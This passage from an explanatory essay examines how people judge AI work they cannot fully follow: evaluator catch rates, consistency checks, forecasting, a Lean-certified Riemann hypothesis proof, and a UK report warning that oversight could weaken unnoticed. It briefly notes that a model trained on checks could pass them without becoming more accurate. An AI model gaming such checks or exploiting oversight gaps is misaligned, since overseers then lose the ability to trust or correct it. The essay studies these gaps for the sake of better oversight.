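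Because the ranges come from the same labels, they add no outside information about the evaluator. By design, each range has only a 75% chance of containing the true rate, so there is a 44% chance that at least one of the two misses its true rate. The method could in principle use limits from other sources, such as an evaluator's record on earlier models. But the grid experiments found that catch rates fall as the judged model improves, so at the frontier an old record would make the evaluator look better than it is.

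### Planted errors, contradictions and future events

Some methods don't need an answer key. For example, a researcher can plant an error in a sound output and so know what the evaluator should find, as in the experiment with altered scores for teaching videos. But the researcher has to understand the output well enough to know it was sound beforehand, and can plant only errors they can think of. If a model's own mistakes are subtler, the measured catch rate will be too high.

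Contradictions are another source of evidence, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to test models on tasks where correctness is hard to judge. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. A model making bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

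Consistency checks can show that a model's error is at least a certain size, but not how large it could be. A model that gives a 60% chance both to an event and to its opposite must be at least 10 points off on one of them, but a model that gives 60% and 40% passes even if the event is almost certain. The grid experiments also found fewer contradictions in the wrong answers of stronger models, so passing becomes weaker evidence of accuracy as models improve. A model trained on the checks could learn to be consistent without becoming more accurate.

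Forecasts avoid this problem because events eventually settle them and the evaluator needs no expertise. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie between people and AI on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. The lead had been about 20 points a year earlier. Evaluators can still use outcomes to rank forecasters even if the bots become far better than everyone who might judge their reasoning.

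Scoring forecasts against outcomes takes time and many questions. For example, suppose two forecasters face a series of events that each have an 80% chance of happening, and one always says 80% while the other says 70%. A common score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The better forecaster leads by an average of only 0.01 per question, but luck shifts the difference on a single question by about 0.08, so it takes about 250 independent questions to separate the two reliably. Forecasts about the coming months also provide little evidence about the quality of a model's advice on a decision whose effects will take decades, or on a plan that nobody carries out.

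### How mathematicians checked the proofs of 2026

Mathematics has the best substitute for an expert's verdict. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a formal proof. In 2026, AI agents solved several famous problems, and formal proofs exist for some of them. Chandra and colleagues cite as examples the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture".

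The Riemann hypothesis was a much larger test. It dates from 1859 and says that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that it came as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper. Alpöge didn't publish the written versions because they ran to more than 250,000 pages.

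No person could have reviewed this in the usual way, but the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it within a day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains that their checks answered four questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

| Question | What the communities checked |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? | It comes from Mathlib's standard definitions, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed repeatedly |
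| Does the code compile? | Dozens of researchers compiled it independently and got identical proof files |
| Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Could it exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

The details of these checks come from 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a report from a Chinese science news site. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs of their own correctness, relative to standard set theory. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the communities announced "full confidence" in the proof. Their certificate covers the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's release also concerned a generalized version, which had not yet been through the same process.

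This is the clearest case of evaluators still being able to judge a model's work when it went far beyond what they could follow. The checker's catch rate doesn't depend on how clever the proof is, so it shouldn't fall as models improve. People mainly have to answer the first question. That was manageable here because the statement is short and experts had studied the definitions for years before anyone had a proof. But a formal statement that a large program is secure could run to many pages, and a model might have written those too. Nobody knows how to write such a statement for business advice or emotional support.

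AI can also help people judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which had no formal version. Within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. It is easier to confirm a reported gap in a proof than to confirm that the proof has no gaps, as with security holes in software.

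### Being right and being understood

The Lean checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes, whom Torres cites, expected mathematicians to accept the proof before any of them understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that extracting its ideas would take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance before it considers an award.

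A mathematician who only needs the result can rely on the certificate and prove further theorems from the hypothesis without reading any of the 17 million lines. But people who understand the argument can also see where else it applies, notice when a formal definition fails to capture what they meant, and judge related work that has no formal proof. A field that accumulates certified results without understanding them could become steadily worse at judging work that a proof checker can't check.

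The volume of new results adds to the problem. OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, and most of them came from a single prompt. Even if every one is correct, people have to decide which are worth the effort to understand.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may now submit more than five papers. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names, and need a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 had reached 1,665 by November.

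These rules test understanding separately from correctness, which seems right. The video is only a modest test, though, because an author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and reviewers can't ask follow-up questions. A live discussion would be harder to fake, but holding 1,665 of them would take reviewers a great deal of time. Public submissions under real names may be more effective, because authors risk their reputations if they can't answer questions about their own paper.

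### Who keeps track of the gap

Outside mathematics, a gap between models and their evaluators could widen without anyone noticing. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, summarizes the institute's report on how well current oversight is likely to last. The report draws on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. It concludes that existing methods largely work for today's systems but depend on properties that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in text that people can read. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because many of the properties oversight relies on are not routinely tracked.

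The report covers four places where an overseer can look for evidence: a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other models. Tracking would also have to cover whether the overseer judges that evidence correctly, because a model could reason in plain English and still make an error that no reader catches.

Developers have published some figures on their evaluators' accuracy, mainly in research papers such as Google DeepMind's on fact-checking and OpenAI's on code critiques. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update include no such figures.

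Figures from separate studies can't show a trend. To show one, a developer would have to publish what share of errors the same raters catch in fresh outputs from each new model. The outputs would need trusted verdicts, which are easiest to get on tasks with formal proofs or thorough tests, where developers depend least on human judgment.
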